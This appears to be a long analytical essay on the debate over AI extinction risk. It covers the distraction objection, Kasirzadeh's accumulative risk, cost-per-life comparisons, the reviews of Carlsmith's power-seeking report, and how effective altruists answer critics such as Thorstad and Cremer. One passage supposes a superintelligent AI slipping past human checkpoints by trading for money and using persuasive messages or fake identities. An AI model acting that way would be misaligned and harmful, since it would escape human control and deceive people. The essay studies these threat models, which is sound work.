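In May 2023 the heads of several AI companies and many leading researchers signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) disagreed in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*

1. A global priority should be urgent as well as important.
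2. Most of the people who signed believe that runaway AI is still some way off and requires a scientific advance that nobody can foresee.
3. AI is already doing serious harm, which we can reduce now.
4. So reducing that harm should come first.

They added that a malicious person with AI's help could probably do anything a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. They also argued that the regulation company leaders wanted would increase those companies' power, and that if the signatories really expected existing systems or their immediate successors to kill everyone, they should shut down their data centers.

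The second premise was doubtful even then, since Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who signed, was predicting human-level AI within a decade. The premise looks much weaker in late 2026, now that AI agents do part of the research at leading companies. The argument about data centers also does not account for competition, since a company that shut down alone would leave AI development to less careful rivals.

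The rest of Lazar and colleagues' case is sensible whether dangerous AI is three years away or thirty. They wanted institutions that reduce today's harms and prepare for later ones. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) also puts present harms first, partly because researchers have limited resources.

### Three popular arguments, reconstructed

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, observe that academics have written at length about existential risk from AI, while skeptics mostly make their case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. They cite Müller and Cannon's paper as one of very few exceptions. This fairly describes the popular arguments but understates the skeptics' academic work. Thorstad's articles on the value of reducing existential risk had already appeared in leading journals, though Swoboda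 and colleagues discuss him as the writer of a blog post about distraction.

To give the popular arguments a proper hearing, they restate three of them as premises and conclusions. The best known is the distraction argument. *Big bang, low bar* discusses one example, a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The reconstruction goes roughly like this:

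1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. It also lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies turn discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to focus on future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. So it distracts from that harm.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect of talk about extinction is real, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy while usually playing down the dangers, so their influence on AI policy may not depend on warnings of extinction. Companies still respond to present harms, as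 Google did when it took its Gemini image generator offline after it produced inaccurate and biased pictures. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible.

These examples show that present harms still get attention, but they don't show how much attention those harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so independent evidence would be useful.

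The second argument, from human frailty, is that AI can cause a catastrophe only through human failings such as carelessness or malice, and that because we already have good reasons to reduce those failings, we need not spend much on studying AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may have to study takeover to learn which failings matter most. They also doubt that a catastrophe requires human failings, since researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still produce a dangerous combination of results. If we call that a failing too, then every technological disaster comes from human frailty, and the premise doesn't help us decide what to do.

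According to the third argument, superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only if people built it, gave it resources, automated the economy, let it control weapons and failed to switch it off. They could prevent the catastrophe by intervening at any of these points. Steven Pinker, for example, advised against building a doomsday computer.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that people have important choices to make, but think most of these checkpoints come too late. A superintelligent system might earn money by trading and win people over with persuasive messages or fake identities. This reply works only if AI becomes that capable, which Thorstad doubts. Carlsmith's argument already allows for a simpler problem, which is that being able to stop something does not make us likely to stop it.

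### Whether extinction crowds out other concerns

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test of the distraction objection. It reports three preregistered survey experiments in which 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. Participants worried much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. Reading about catastrophe made them more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms.

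The experiments are good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and discusses the experiments alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. Nobody seems to have measured how much money or legislative time concern about extinction has taken from other AI problems.

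Concern about extinction does not seem to dominate expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of AI risk worried them most for 2025–2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by centralization of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so no single worry dominated. The five-year period may have discouraged experts from choosing more distant dangers.

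Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public action and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. People who want action on extinction risk may therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

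### Catastrophe by accumulation

The distraction argument treats present harms and existential risk as rivals. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that the first could lead to the second. She distinguishes a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligent AI, from an *accumulative* one, in which smaller harms weaken society until some further shock makes it collapse for good. Her argument for taking the accumulative kind seriously is roughly this:

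1. AI can do many kinds of limited damage to economies, politics and security.
2. These systems depend on one another, so damage to one can spread and make the others weaker.
3. Once they are weak enough, a modest shock could cause a collapse from which humanity never recovers.
4. So AI could cause an existential catastrophe without any system seizing power.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Personalized propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, while governments respond to unrest with more surveillance, which causes more unrest. Each problem might be manageable alone. An earlier paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), similarly considers how existing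 kinds of AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war.

Kasirzadeh's argument widens the debate, because someone can reject both the singularity hypothesis and the argument from power-seeking and still think AI poses an existential risk. It also answers Crary's question about indirect causes in a way she might welcome. The third premise is the weak point, because a society could suffer terribly and still rebuild within a few centuries. Kasirzadeh's scenario shows how damage might spread, but it gives little reason to think it would be permanent.

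### AI safety without longtermism

Many people who worry about AI expect the danger within a decade or two, so they do not need longtermism to explain why it matters. If AI might soon kill everyone alive, almost any moral view gives us a strong reason to prevent it. Even Setiya's neutrality allows for this, because it applies only to people who might be added to the world.

We can test this by counting only the 8 billion people alive now. Suppose, as Greaves and MacAskill do, that a billion dollars of AI safety spending removes 1% of the risk, and suppose that the catastrophe would come soon and kill everyone. Bednets cost about $4,000 per life saved.

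| Estimate of the risk | Probability | Lives saved per $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumption | 0.1% | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| Thorstad's rough figure for all existential risks | 0.17% | 130,000 | $7,500 |
| Carlsmith in 2021 | 5% | 4 million | $250 |
| Soares | 77% | 62 million | $16 |

AI safety does more good than bednets if the risk is above about 0.3%. Even at the figure in the first row, it would be a bargain for the United States government, whose agencies typically value preventing one death at around $10 million or more. These figures make AI safety look somewhat better than it is, because Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates run to 2070 and include outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered. But they show that the case for work on AI risk does not depend on longtermism.

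Most objections about the size of the future do not apply to an argument for AI risk work based on the interests of people alive today. These include Setiya's appeal to neutrality and Thorstad's arguments about constant risk, falling birth rates and the scope of longtermism. Crary's complaint that longtermists neglect living people also loses much of its force, although her objection to rich donors setting public priorities does not. Lazar and colleagues can still argue that present harms deserve the money more, but they then have to compare costs and benefits for the same people.

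The objections about AI itself still apply and become more important. They include Thorstad's doubts about explosive growth, his and Gallow's doubts about power-seeking, distrust of estimates based on judgment, and the worry that safety work may backfire. Longtermists who count 10^24 future people can still favor safety work if the risk is a tenth as large, but without those people its advantage over other causes is much smaller. If Thorstad's objection to instrumental convergence lowers Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate to 0.5%, saving a life through AI safety costs about $2,500. If a billion dollars also removes only half as much of the risk as Greaves and MacAskill assume, the cost rises to $5,000, and bednets save lives for less.

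## What critics mean when they say they are ignored

Thorstad counted at least 115 posts on the Effective Altruism Forum that had discussed his work by March 2026. He gave the figure in *Getting it right (Part 4: Criticism)*, a post that praises effective altruists for how they treat critics. Yet some of his readers say the movement ignores him. Both can be true, because people can discuss an argument at length without answering it, and even if they do answer it, they may not change what they do.

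### Five grades of engagement

Responses to a critique differ in how much they do with it.

- Notice: someone mentions or describes the critique. For example, Harris, in *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, explained Thorstad's paper for the website of the Global Priorities Institute, where Thorstad had worked.
- Reply: someone responds to the critic, whether or not the response deals with the argument. Trammell emailed Thorstad an objection to his paper on the time of perils in November and followed up in February. He says Thorstad replied only that he had been too busy to consider it.
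- Answer: the response addresses the premise under attack, as when Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defended the growth assumptions that Thorstad disputes.
- Concession: someone accepts that the critic is right about something. Ord agreed with Thorstad that one careless generation could use up the risk that a hundred thousand later ones could afford.
- Revision: a model, an estimate or a decision changes. In the comments on *Effective altruism before the memes started* (2021), one person gave Greaves and MacAskill's revised paper on longtermism as an example, pointing to its discussion of fanaticism.

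Not every critique deserves every grade of response. A mistaken objection is best met with a good answer and no revision. Revisions are also hard to trace to a critic. Greaves and MacAskill may have discussed fanaticism because of early critics, because a colleague raised it, or because they saw the problem themselves.

Some responses don't name the critic, so a search for the critic's name could miss them. In 2021 Torres attacked longtermism in Current Affairs. MacAskill soon corrected some misconceptions about longtermism in forum comments that didn't mention the article. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice to effective altruists, advertised an interview as a response to such concerns, also without mentioning the article.

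### No reply from the people who matter

In May 2025 Mathers asked on the forum whether any leading effective altruist organization, or at least a leading longtermist, had responded to Thorstad's arguments about the number of future people. He knew people had discussed them in forum comments but wanted something more official. He asked because 80,000 Hours had made AI risk its main cause, partly on longtermist grounds, and Open Philanthropy was spending a lot on projects that might be among the best uses of its money only if longtermism is true. Mathers thought it was great that the Global Priorities Institute had employed someone to attack its best-known theory, but he saw little point in asking for serious criticism if people then mostly ignored it.

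This complaint is partly about who replies and partly about where they reply. Ord, a leading longtermist, answered Thorstad's paper on moral mathematics in some detail, but in a forum discussion. His answer counts when judging whether Thorstad's premises survive, but it gives only his own view and doesn't explain why an organization still spends its money as it does.

In his response to Mathers, Trammell says he thinks Greaves and MacAskill refuted *The scope of longtermism* before Thorstad wrote it. An earlier paper can contain a good answer to a critique, but Greaves and MacAskill weren't responding to Thorstad, and a reader who doesn't know their paper will think nobody has answered him.

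The complaint is older than Thorstad's blog. *Effective altruism before the memes started*, by a writer named Devin, compares MacAskill's responses to two critiques. In 2013, a consultant and the head of the charity-rating organization Charity Navigator published an attack on what they called "defective altruism". MacAskill emailed them to find the core of their disagreement, then published a short, polite response in the same place. Devin thought Torres's 2021 article was better than that attack in every way, but could find almost no response to it from MacAskill.

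Commenters pointed out that Haydn Belfield had published a response to Torres, and said that MacAskill didn't have to answer every critic himself. Devin accepted that the movement couldn't respond to everyone who deserved a response. He wanted effective altruists to admit this instead of being quick to accuse critics of bad faith.

Crary makes a broader complaint in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), that the movement's advocates act as if they had no serious critics. Some of them claim that effective altruism doesn't depend on any moral theory. Crary thinks they can believe this only because they don't know the ethical traditions that her kind of criticism comes from. A reply to one paper would not satisfy her, because she thinks her opponents haven't read enough to understand the objection.

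People also disagree about whether anyone owes critics a reply. In a later argument about another critic, Carla Zoe Cremer, one forum user disliked the attitude that "you owe us answers". He would rather critics said they were curious about replies and let demand for answers grow if others agreed. Cremer argued on the forum that outsiders can demand answers because effective altruists say they are assessing risks on behalf of all humanity. She said that if she is one of the people they intend to protect, they should tell her who decides how to do it and why.

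Her argument is more convincing about organizations than about individual philosophers. A philosopher who defends longtermism in a journal has no special duty to answer every later paper, but an organization that directs large sums of money because of longtermist arguments should be able to explain why it thinks the main objections fail.

### Notice without revision

A commenter on Thorstad's December 2024 blog update praised his papers but was disheartened by how they had been received. The commenter thought people had briefly acknowledged the paper on moral mathematics and then ignored it, and doubted that a paper in *Science* or *Nature* would have been treated the same way. *Ethics*, which published the paper, is about as prestigious among moral philosophers as those journals are among scientists.

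This commenter wanted new numbers. Thorstad had criticized some of the few explicit models of what longtermist projects achieve, so a natural response would be to correct them or build better ones. The commenter had seen none that included background risk, and found that longtermists became vague when pressed to compare their projects with bednets or cash transfers. But the commenter acknowledged that they might have missed some, and asked people to send examples.

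That is a modest request, because a model can include background risk without accepting Thorstad's conclusion. A longtermist who thinks the danger will soon pass could use a lower risk figure for later centuries and defend it. Readers could then see how much the result depends on that assumption. Ord's answer to Thorstad gives a reason to choose optimistic figures, but it doesn't replace a published model that uses them.

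Outside reviews can also fail to change anything. Thorstad wrote on the forum that Open Philanthropy used to commission academic reviews of some of its better-known reports, that some of the reviews were unenthusiastic, and that the organization didn't always act on them. He didn't say which reviews he meant, and a funder may have good reasons to reject a reviewer's advice. But his remark explains why some critics care so much about revision, since a funder can ask for criticism, pay for it and publish it without changing its decisions.

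Cremer tells a similar story about her proposals for reforming the movement, which included protecting whistleblowers and spreading funding decisions among more people. She met MacAskill, then emailed him some first steps, such as collecting data and testing decentralized funding on a small scale. She says he told her he was busy and would pass the email to his team, and that she never heard back from anyone.

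In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors. Cremer says MacAskill then tweeted that he had been wrong to give such measures low priority. If so, he conceded the point only after the collapse. In her Vox article *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), she argued that a movement can't rely on well-meaning individuals and needs institutions to restrain excessive risk-taking.

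She says her reforms might have made it easier for someone to raise the alarm, though she doesn't claim they would have prevented the collapse. She thinks they were good ideas regardless. She also agrees that FTX had tried one of them by letting other people hand out some of its grants. When Griffes (2023) shared the Vox article on the forum, one commenter found "some very legitimate concerns" in it and hoped people would act on the points where they agreed with her, not just talk about them.

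Cremer complains about how the movement governs itself, while Thorstad's readers complain about estimates of the value of its work. FTX's collapse is some evidence for her view that the movement handled risk badly, but it has no bearing on whether Thorstad is right about the number of future people.

### A different claim in place of an answer

Thorstad's clearest complaint is about people who change the claim, as he thinks defenders of a "weak" singularity hypothesis do. He told Into AI Safety that he has more sympathy for those who give up the original argument. They say the hypothesis was never well grounded in data, and that better arguments for worrying about AI don't need an intelligence explosion.

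Proponents can respond to a critique by giving up the argument, or by weakening its claim while keeping its name. Either way, they may remain equally worried about AI. Giving up the argument is a concession, even if they still reach the same conclusion by another route. Keeping the name hides the concession, and newcomers may think the original argument survived.

*Rebooting the singularity* doesn't quite fit Thorstad's complaint, because Kirk-Giannini and Davidson label their weak hypothesis as weak and defend the strong one too. Thorstad grants that opposing models exist, and mentions one from Epoch AI and attempts by people at Open Philanthropy. His complaint is about what people usually say to him, so one good answer doesn't refute it.

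Critics can change the claim too. "Democratising Risk", a paper by Cremer and Luke Kemp, says that Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" argues for extreme surveillance and policing to prevent existential catastrophe. A commenter objected that Bostrom says only that these would be among the few ways out if new technology made the devastation of civilization extremely likely, and that he isn't sure it does. Bostrom also discusses how despots might abuse such powers. Cremer replied that what matters is how readers interpret his work. He had published the paper in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, and had written a popular article that ended with advice for people who could influence policing or global governance.

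Her reply raises a serious but separate concern about whether it was reckless to publish the surveillance idea in that form, given its likely effects. The commenter was still right about whether Bostrom recommended surveillance. Another commenter sided with Cremer on the effects, complaining that effective altruists use philosophical writings to guide policy and then, when someone objects, insist that the writings were only hypothetical.

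Some longtermists think Thorstad avoids their main argument, which is that even a small chance of a vast future is enough to make their case. His papers typically conclude that the arguments for a claim, such as the time of perils hypothesis, are inconclusive, without saying how probable he thinks the claim is. Thorstad explained on the forum that academic readers already know that uncertainty matters and dislike being told what to think. He said that if he put a probability on the time of perils, referees would say his arguments hadn't established it and make him remove it.

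That is a fair account of journals, but Thorstad's opponents can't tell how likely he thinks an "inconclusive" claim is, so they may end up answering a claim he doesn't make. Someone who reads the word as a 1% chance and someone who reads it as one in a million will disagree enormously about what reducing existential risk is worth.

### A price for criticizing

The most serious complaint is that people who criticize the movement's ideas suffer for it. Cremer and Kemp made it in late December 2021, in a forum post called *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. Both worked on existential risk, and Cremer had been a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their paper, they argued that the field lacked a rigorous method and that one "techno-utopian" approach dominated it, mixing particular moral values into the analysis of risk. They wanted more varied approaches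 and more democratic decisions.

Cremer and Kemp said they had written 28 versions of their paper and shown it to more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. They said many effective altruists had judged the arguments fairly and improved them, but others had accused the pair of bad intentions or poor scholarship, and some had tried to stop them from publishing. They wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Senior scholars had told them privately that people who criticized central figures could lose their funding. "We don't know if these concerns are warranted," they added. Other effective altruists thanked them in private but didn't want to be named.

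Several people who influence funding responded publicly. MacAskill, who was on holiday and had only skimmed the paper, said he was sorry about what the critics had been through and offered to help fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. A funder named Nick promised that such criticism wouldn't count against anyone in his decisions. Another commenter, who thought the paper made some valid points, wrote that whoever had warned the critics about funders hadn't spoken for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants to effective altruist projects, was also interested in paying for critiques.

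These replies address the complaint and barely discuss the paper's arguments. Other commenters did discuss the arguments, some harshly. A user called Rubi thought the paper tried to cover too much and ignored obvious counterarguments. For instance, Cremer and Kemp questioned the policy of slowing down dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones without presenting the case for it. Cremer answered that they were listing open questions, and that nobody expected the field's best-known papers to address every possible objection.

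Rubi also wrote that researchers who consistently make bad arguments should eventually lose their funding. Cremer read this as a hint about her and Kemp. Rubi denied it and said their paper was well within acceptable limits. Another commenter agreed with the principle but thought funders would often find it hard to tell bad work from work they disagree with. A critic could therefore lose a grant even if nobody meant to punish criticism, and neither the critic nor the funder could be sure whether the reason was the quality of the work or its conclusions.

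The funders' promises are good evidence that they didn't want to punish critics, but weaker evidence that critics had nothing to lose, because Cremer and Kemp were mostly describing what colleagues feared and how they behaved as a result. Another critical post on the forum argued that if fear stops people from publishing criticism, there will be few examples. That is true, but there would also be few examples if there were little fear. The private thanks and requests for anonymity are better evidence, though only Cremer and Kemp can say how many there were.

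Readers later learned that Torres had helped write an early draft, and some then saw the hostile reviews differently. By then Torres was publicly denouncing longtermism, while Cremer and Kemp had described themselves as longtermists. Cremer explained that she joined the project in December 2020, when Torres and Kemp had a draft she thought needed major rewriting. She and Kemp parted with Torres because they wanted a different tone and content, and because Torres had already published large parts of the draft as a short book. She admitted that Torres's reputation among effective altruists was one factor. But she said the reviewers whose reactions she had described didn't know Torres had been involved, so Torres's involvement can't explain those reactions.

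Cremer also wrote that effective altruists had been kind to her since the paper came out. The pressure she reports therefore came mostly before publication, when colleagues could still hope to change her mind. Public replies are poor evidence of whether critics faced such pressure.

Torres goes much further, alleging in *The "Mark Fuentes" Article Is Libelous* that the effective altruist community targets critics with lies, harassment and threats of violence. This is Torres's own account of a bitter personal dispute, and it doesn't establish who was responsible or whether anyone in the movement's leadership knew. Even if all of it is true, the mistreatment of a critic doesn't show whether anyone has answered the criticism.

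### How Thorstad describes his own treatment

Thorstad doesn't say that effective altruists ignore him. He has written that they often read his criticisms in full and react more openly than many of his other communities, including academic ones. He added that he couldn't claim he had never been frightened or never changed how he spoke in order to be heard. He didn't want to speak for people who make other kinds of criticism.

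In *Getting it right*, he lists what the movement has spent on criticism of itself. The Effective Altruism Forum ran a $120,000 contest for critiques in 2022, and Open Philanthropy held a $225,000 contest for challenges to its views on AI in 2023. The grant-making platform Manifund gave his blog twice what he had asked for, within a day. He says he doesn't do half as much to promote criticism of his own views.

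Thorstad discloses a financial connection to the people he praises, but he criticizes them so often that his praise seems unlikely to be flattery. His evidence, though, is mostly about whether critics get noticed and receive replies. He describes only "several" of the 115 posts as critical evaluations of his arguments, and a prize for new criticism doesn't show that anyone has answered earlier criticism. So the movement could welcome critics, as he says, and still not have updated its models, as his readers say.

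He describes a different kind of indifference among academic philosophers. He says that when leading journals reject his critiques, it is most often because referees or editors think the positions he attacks are too weak to deserve comment. An editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected his paper on power-seeking theorems, calling most of the work it criticized "computer scientists verging into bad philosophy of mind and futurism". The editor worried that even a hostile article might make that work look respectable.

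A referee for Thorstad's paper on moral mathematics thought it was too gentle. Thorstad had written that, under many assumptions, the value of reducing existential risk would be far from astronomical. In response, he wrote instead that short-term projects would often do more good than longtermist ones, even in models that leading effective altruists had proposed. Longtermists therefore have to answer a stronger claim than the one he first submitted.

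## The documented replies, and the missing ones

Nearly every critique described so far has received at least one reply that addresses its premises. Academics and forum writers wrote most of these replies. People who direct money to AI safety have more often responded by funding further criticism than by arguing publicly with a particular critic.

The table lists the main exchanges and the highest grade each one reached. The last row covers MacAskill's criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and Rob Bensinger's reply. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Bensinger works with Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

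| Critique | Who responded | Where | Grade | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commentators on Chalmers's case for a singularity | Chalmers | Journal symposium | Revision | He gave one supporting argument a secondary role |
| Müller and Cannon on two senses of "intelligence" | Haggstrom | Paper | Answer | None traced |
| Reviewers of Carlsmith's report | Carlsmith | Notes on the reviews and later posts | Slight revision | He admitted a gap and moved a little toward later reviewers |
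| Thorstad on explosive growth | Kirk-Giannini and Davidson | Paper | Answer | They defend a weak hypothesis as well as the strong one |
| Objections to power-seeking theorems | Turner | Essay | Concession | Turner regrets the work on them |
| Gallow and Thorstad on instrumental convergence | Tarsney | Paper | Concession | He grants that the claim may predict little |
| Thorstad on constant risk | Shulman | Online comment | Answer | None traced |
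| Thorstad on moral mathematics | Ord | Forum discussion | Concession | None traced |
| Thorstad on the scope of longtermism | Trammell | Forum comments | Answer | None traced |
| Setiya on neutrality | Chappell | Essay | Answer | None traced |
| Cremer and Kemp on how critics fare | MacAskill and several funders | Forum comments | Reply | Promises not to penalize critics |
| MacAskill on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Bensinger | Forum post | Concession | Both men admitted mistakes |

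"None traced" means nobody is known to have credited the critic in a model, estimate or decision, though somebody may have changed their mind without saying so. Turner's concession isn't a reply to Thorstad, since the essay gives Turner's own reasons. In four rows, the only response is in online comments, which a philosopher searching the journals would miss.

### Chalmers and his commentators

The broadest exchange, and one of the earliest, was a *Journal of Consciousness Studies* symposium of 26 commentaries on Chalmers's 2010 paper. The 28 commentators included nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. Chalmers wrote a long reply. By his rough count, fifteen of the commentaries endorsed the idea of a singularity or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly skeptical and seven were thoroughly skeptical.

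Chalmers broke his argument into premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false, but he thought this had only partly worked. Of the seven thorough skeptics, three discussed his arguments in detail, and the other four expressed doubts "without really engaging these arguments". Thorstad's readers now make the same complaint about those who defend the risk arguments.

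One of the three, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that a series of improvements can reach a limit if each is much smaller than the last. Gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, for example, never add up to more than 20. Chalmers replied that he had defined the steps so that each is at least as large as some fixed minimum. A skeptic therefore has to explain why steps of that size would stop coming, which McDermott's formal point doesn't do. Thorstad offers an explanation, arguing that good ideas become harder to find. So Chalmers's reply answers McDermott's objection but leaves Thorstad's open.

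Selmer Bringsjord, another of the three, argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer can't create a machine of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers answered that this wouldn't prevent enormous growth in intelligence. If human minds are ordinary computers, mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, and nobody has shown that people are near the top of it.

The economist Robin Hanson found Chalmers's conclusion too weak to be interesting, because human intelligence is rising anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rising three points a decade would gain only 90 points in 300 years. He had in mind a much larger jump, the size of the difference between a mouse and a person.

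Chalmers made his clearest concession about the argument from evolution. In its simple form, the argument is that evolution produced human intelligence, so people should be able to produce something similar by artificial evolution. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who were sympathetic to Chalmers's conclusion, objected that intelligence may evolve on hardly any planets. Anyone able to ask how easily intelligence evolves would still live on one of those planets, so our own existence is weak evidence that it is easy to produce. Arkady Plotnitsky separately worried that the process might be too complex to copy. In response, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and made brain emulation the main support for his first premise.

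McDermott and Daniel Dennett each suggested that other dangers deserved more attention. McDermott named environmental collapse followed by nuclear war, and Dennett named our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. This is a good answer to the distraction argument when the field is that small, but it doesn't settle how much funding should go to adding more people.

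### Carlsmith's reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked a varied group to review Carlsmith's report while it was still a draft. According to the instructions in Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Carlsmith would normally see the answers so that he could use them to improve the next version. In December 2021, Carlsmith published *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a collection of ten reviews with some of his own responses, and later added two more reviews. One economist declined to make a review public. The first page of Carlsmith's report now links to the collection.

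The reviewers put probabilities on his premises. The table gives the probabilities for three of the six premises and each person's overall estimate. Levinstein, Tarsney, Thorstad and Wallace are academic philosophers.

| Reviewer | Feasibility | Difficulty | Disempowerment | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares (shorter version of the argument) | 85% | 95% | not separate | over 77% |
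| Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 65% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 80% | 90% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
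| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | none given | far below 1% | under 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

The twelve reviewers' median estimate is about 3%, but a few very high estimates raise the average to about 17%. Open Philanthropy clearly didn't choose only people who agreed with its researcher. Seven of the twelve thought the risk was lower than he did, and the highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest.

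Some of the low estimates depended mostly on timing. Wallace thought there was only a 10% chance that people could affordably build the relevant kind of AI by 2070. If we replace that with 100%, to reflect how far AI agents have come by late 2026, and keep his other numbers, his estimate rises from about 2% to 17%. The same change raises Aschenbrenner's estimate only to about 2% and Garfinkel's to 1.4%.

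Thorstad's total hardly changes, because he was already more confident about Feasibility than Carlsmith. He differed from Carlsmith by a factor of 400 on Difficulty and 80 on Disempowerment. In his review, he asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that any loss of power would be permanent. His estimates partly answer the complaint that he never says how improbable he thinks a claim is, at least as of 2021.

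They also change an earlier comparison. If the risk is one in five million and 10^14 people are still to live, a billion dollars of AI safety spending saves 200,000 lives on Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, fewer than the 250,000 that bednets would save. Thorstad's risk estimate would then be enough to reverse their conclusion without his arguments about the size of the future, though not if 10^24 people are still to live.

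But even a little doubt about an estimate this low can raise it greatly. Someone who mostly trusts Thorstad but gives Carlsmith's 5% estimate a 1% chance of being right ends up with a risk of about 0.05%, which is 2,500 times Thorstad's figure. To stay near his figure, a reader has to be almost certain that Carlsmith and most of the other reviewers are wrong, and Thorstad's published arguments don't support that much certainty.

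Carlsmith made a partial concession on the premise that Thorstad attacked hardest. In a later comment that refers back to his answer to Thorstad, he accepted that instrumental convergence alone doesn't show that real systems would seek power. Showing that, he wrote, requires assessing how hard it is to control a system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances together. He thought his report should have been more explicit about this, and he described the relevant section as more a catalog of challenges than a direct argument. This is the best-documented concession to Thorstad on AI itself. Carlsmith worked for a major funder, but he was writing as the report's author, not announcing a change in the funder's grants.

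Other reviewers thought the report's structure made the risk look too small. Lifland said the premises left out some scenarios, such as people deploying systems that don't look attractive, and he gave 35–40% for an existential catastrophe of any kind involving AI. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He shared Soares's worry about the multi-stage fallacy.

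In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid for another round. The forecasting company Good Judgment recruited 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, and gave them a similar survey with an extra question about the multi-stage fallacy. Their combined estimate was 1%. They gave Disempowerment 5%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%. Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat toward their estimates, but not heavily.

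That was a small revision. In between, his estimate had risen from 5% to more than 10%, while seven of the first ten published reviewers were below 5%. His failure to move toward most of the reviewers does not by itself show that the reviews failed, because a reviewer's estimate is not evidence in the way a reviewer's argument is, and three of the ten thought he had been too optimistic.

### Institutional support for Thorstad

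Effective altruists have also funded a critic. Thorstad told Into AI Safety that their money paid for most of his fellowship at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and that in October 2025 he still had a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from Silicon Valley. The institute published his critique of power-seeking theorems as a working paper in 2024, after he had left.

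He has also presented his work to audiences inside the movement. He spoke about *High risk, low reward* at effective altruism conferences in Oxford and Cambridge. He gave a talk on the singularity hypothesis at an online effective altruism conference in 2024 and to an AI safety reading group, and spoke about the scope of longtermism at a workshop on global priorities research at Oxford.

*Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025), the movement's main academic collection, is a different kind of cooperation. As one of its three editors, Thorstad helped publish some of the arguments he attacks, including the paper that Trammell thinks refuted him in advance. His role suggests that longtermists were not trying to keep him at a distance.

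This is strong evidence that parts of the movement wanted Thorstad's work to exist and helped it reach an audience. It is much weaker evidence about how critics in general are treated, because he shares so many of the movement's moral assumptions. Cremer and Kemp, who questioned its leadership and values, describe a far less friendly reception. Funding a critic also doesn't answer his arguments, since a funder can pay for a paper and invite its author to speak without ever saying which premise it rejects.

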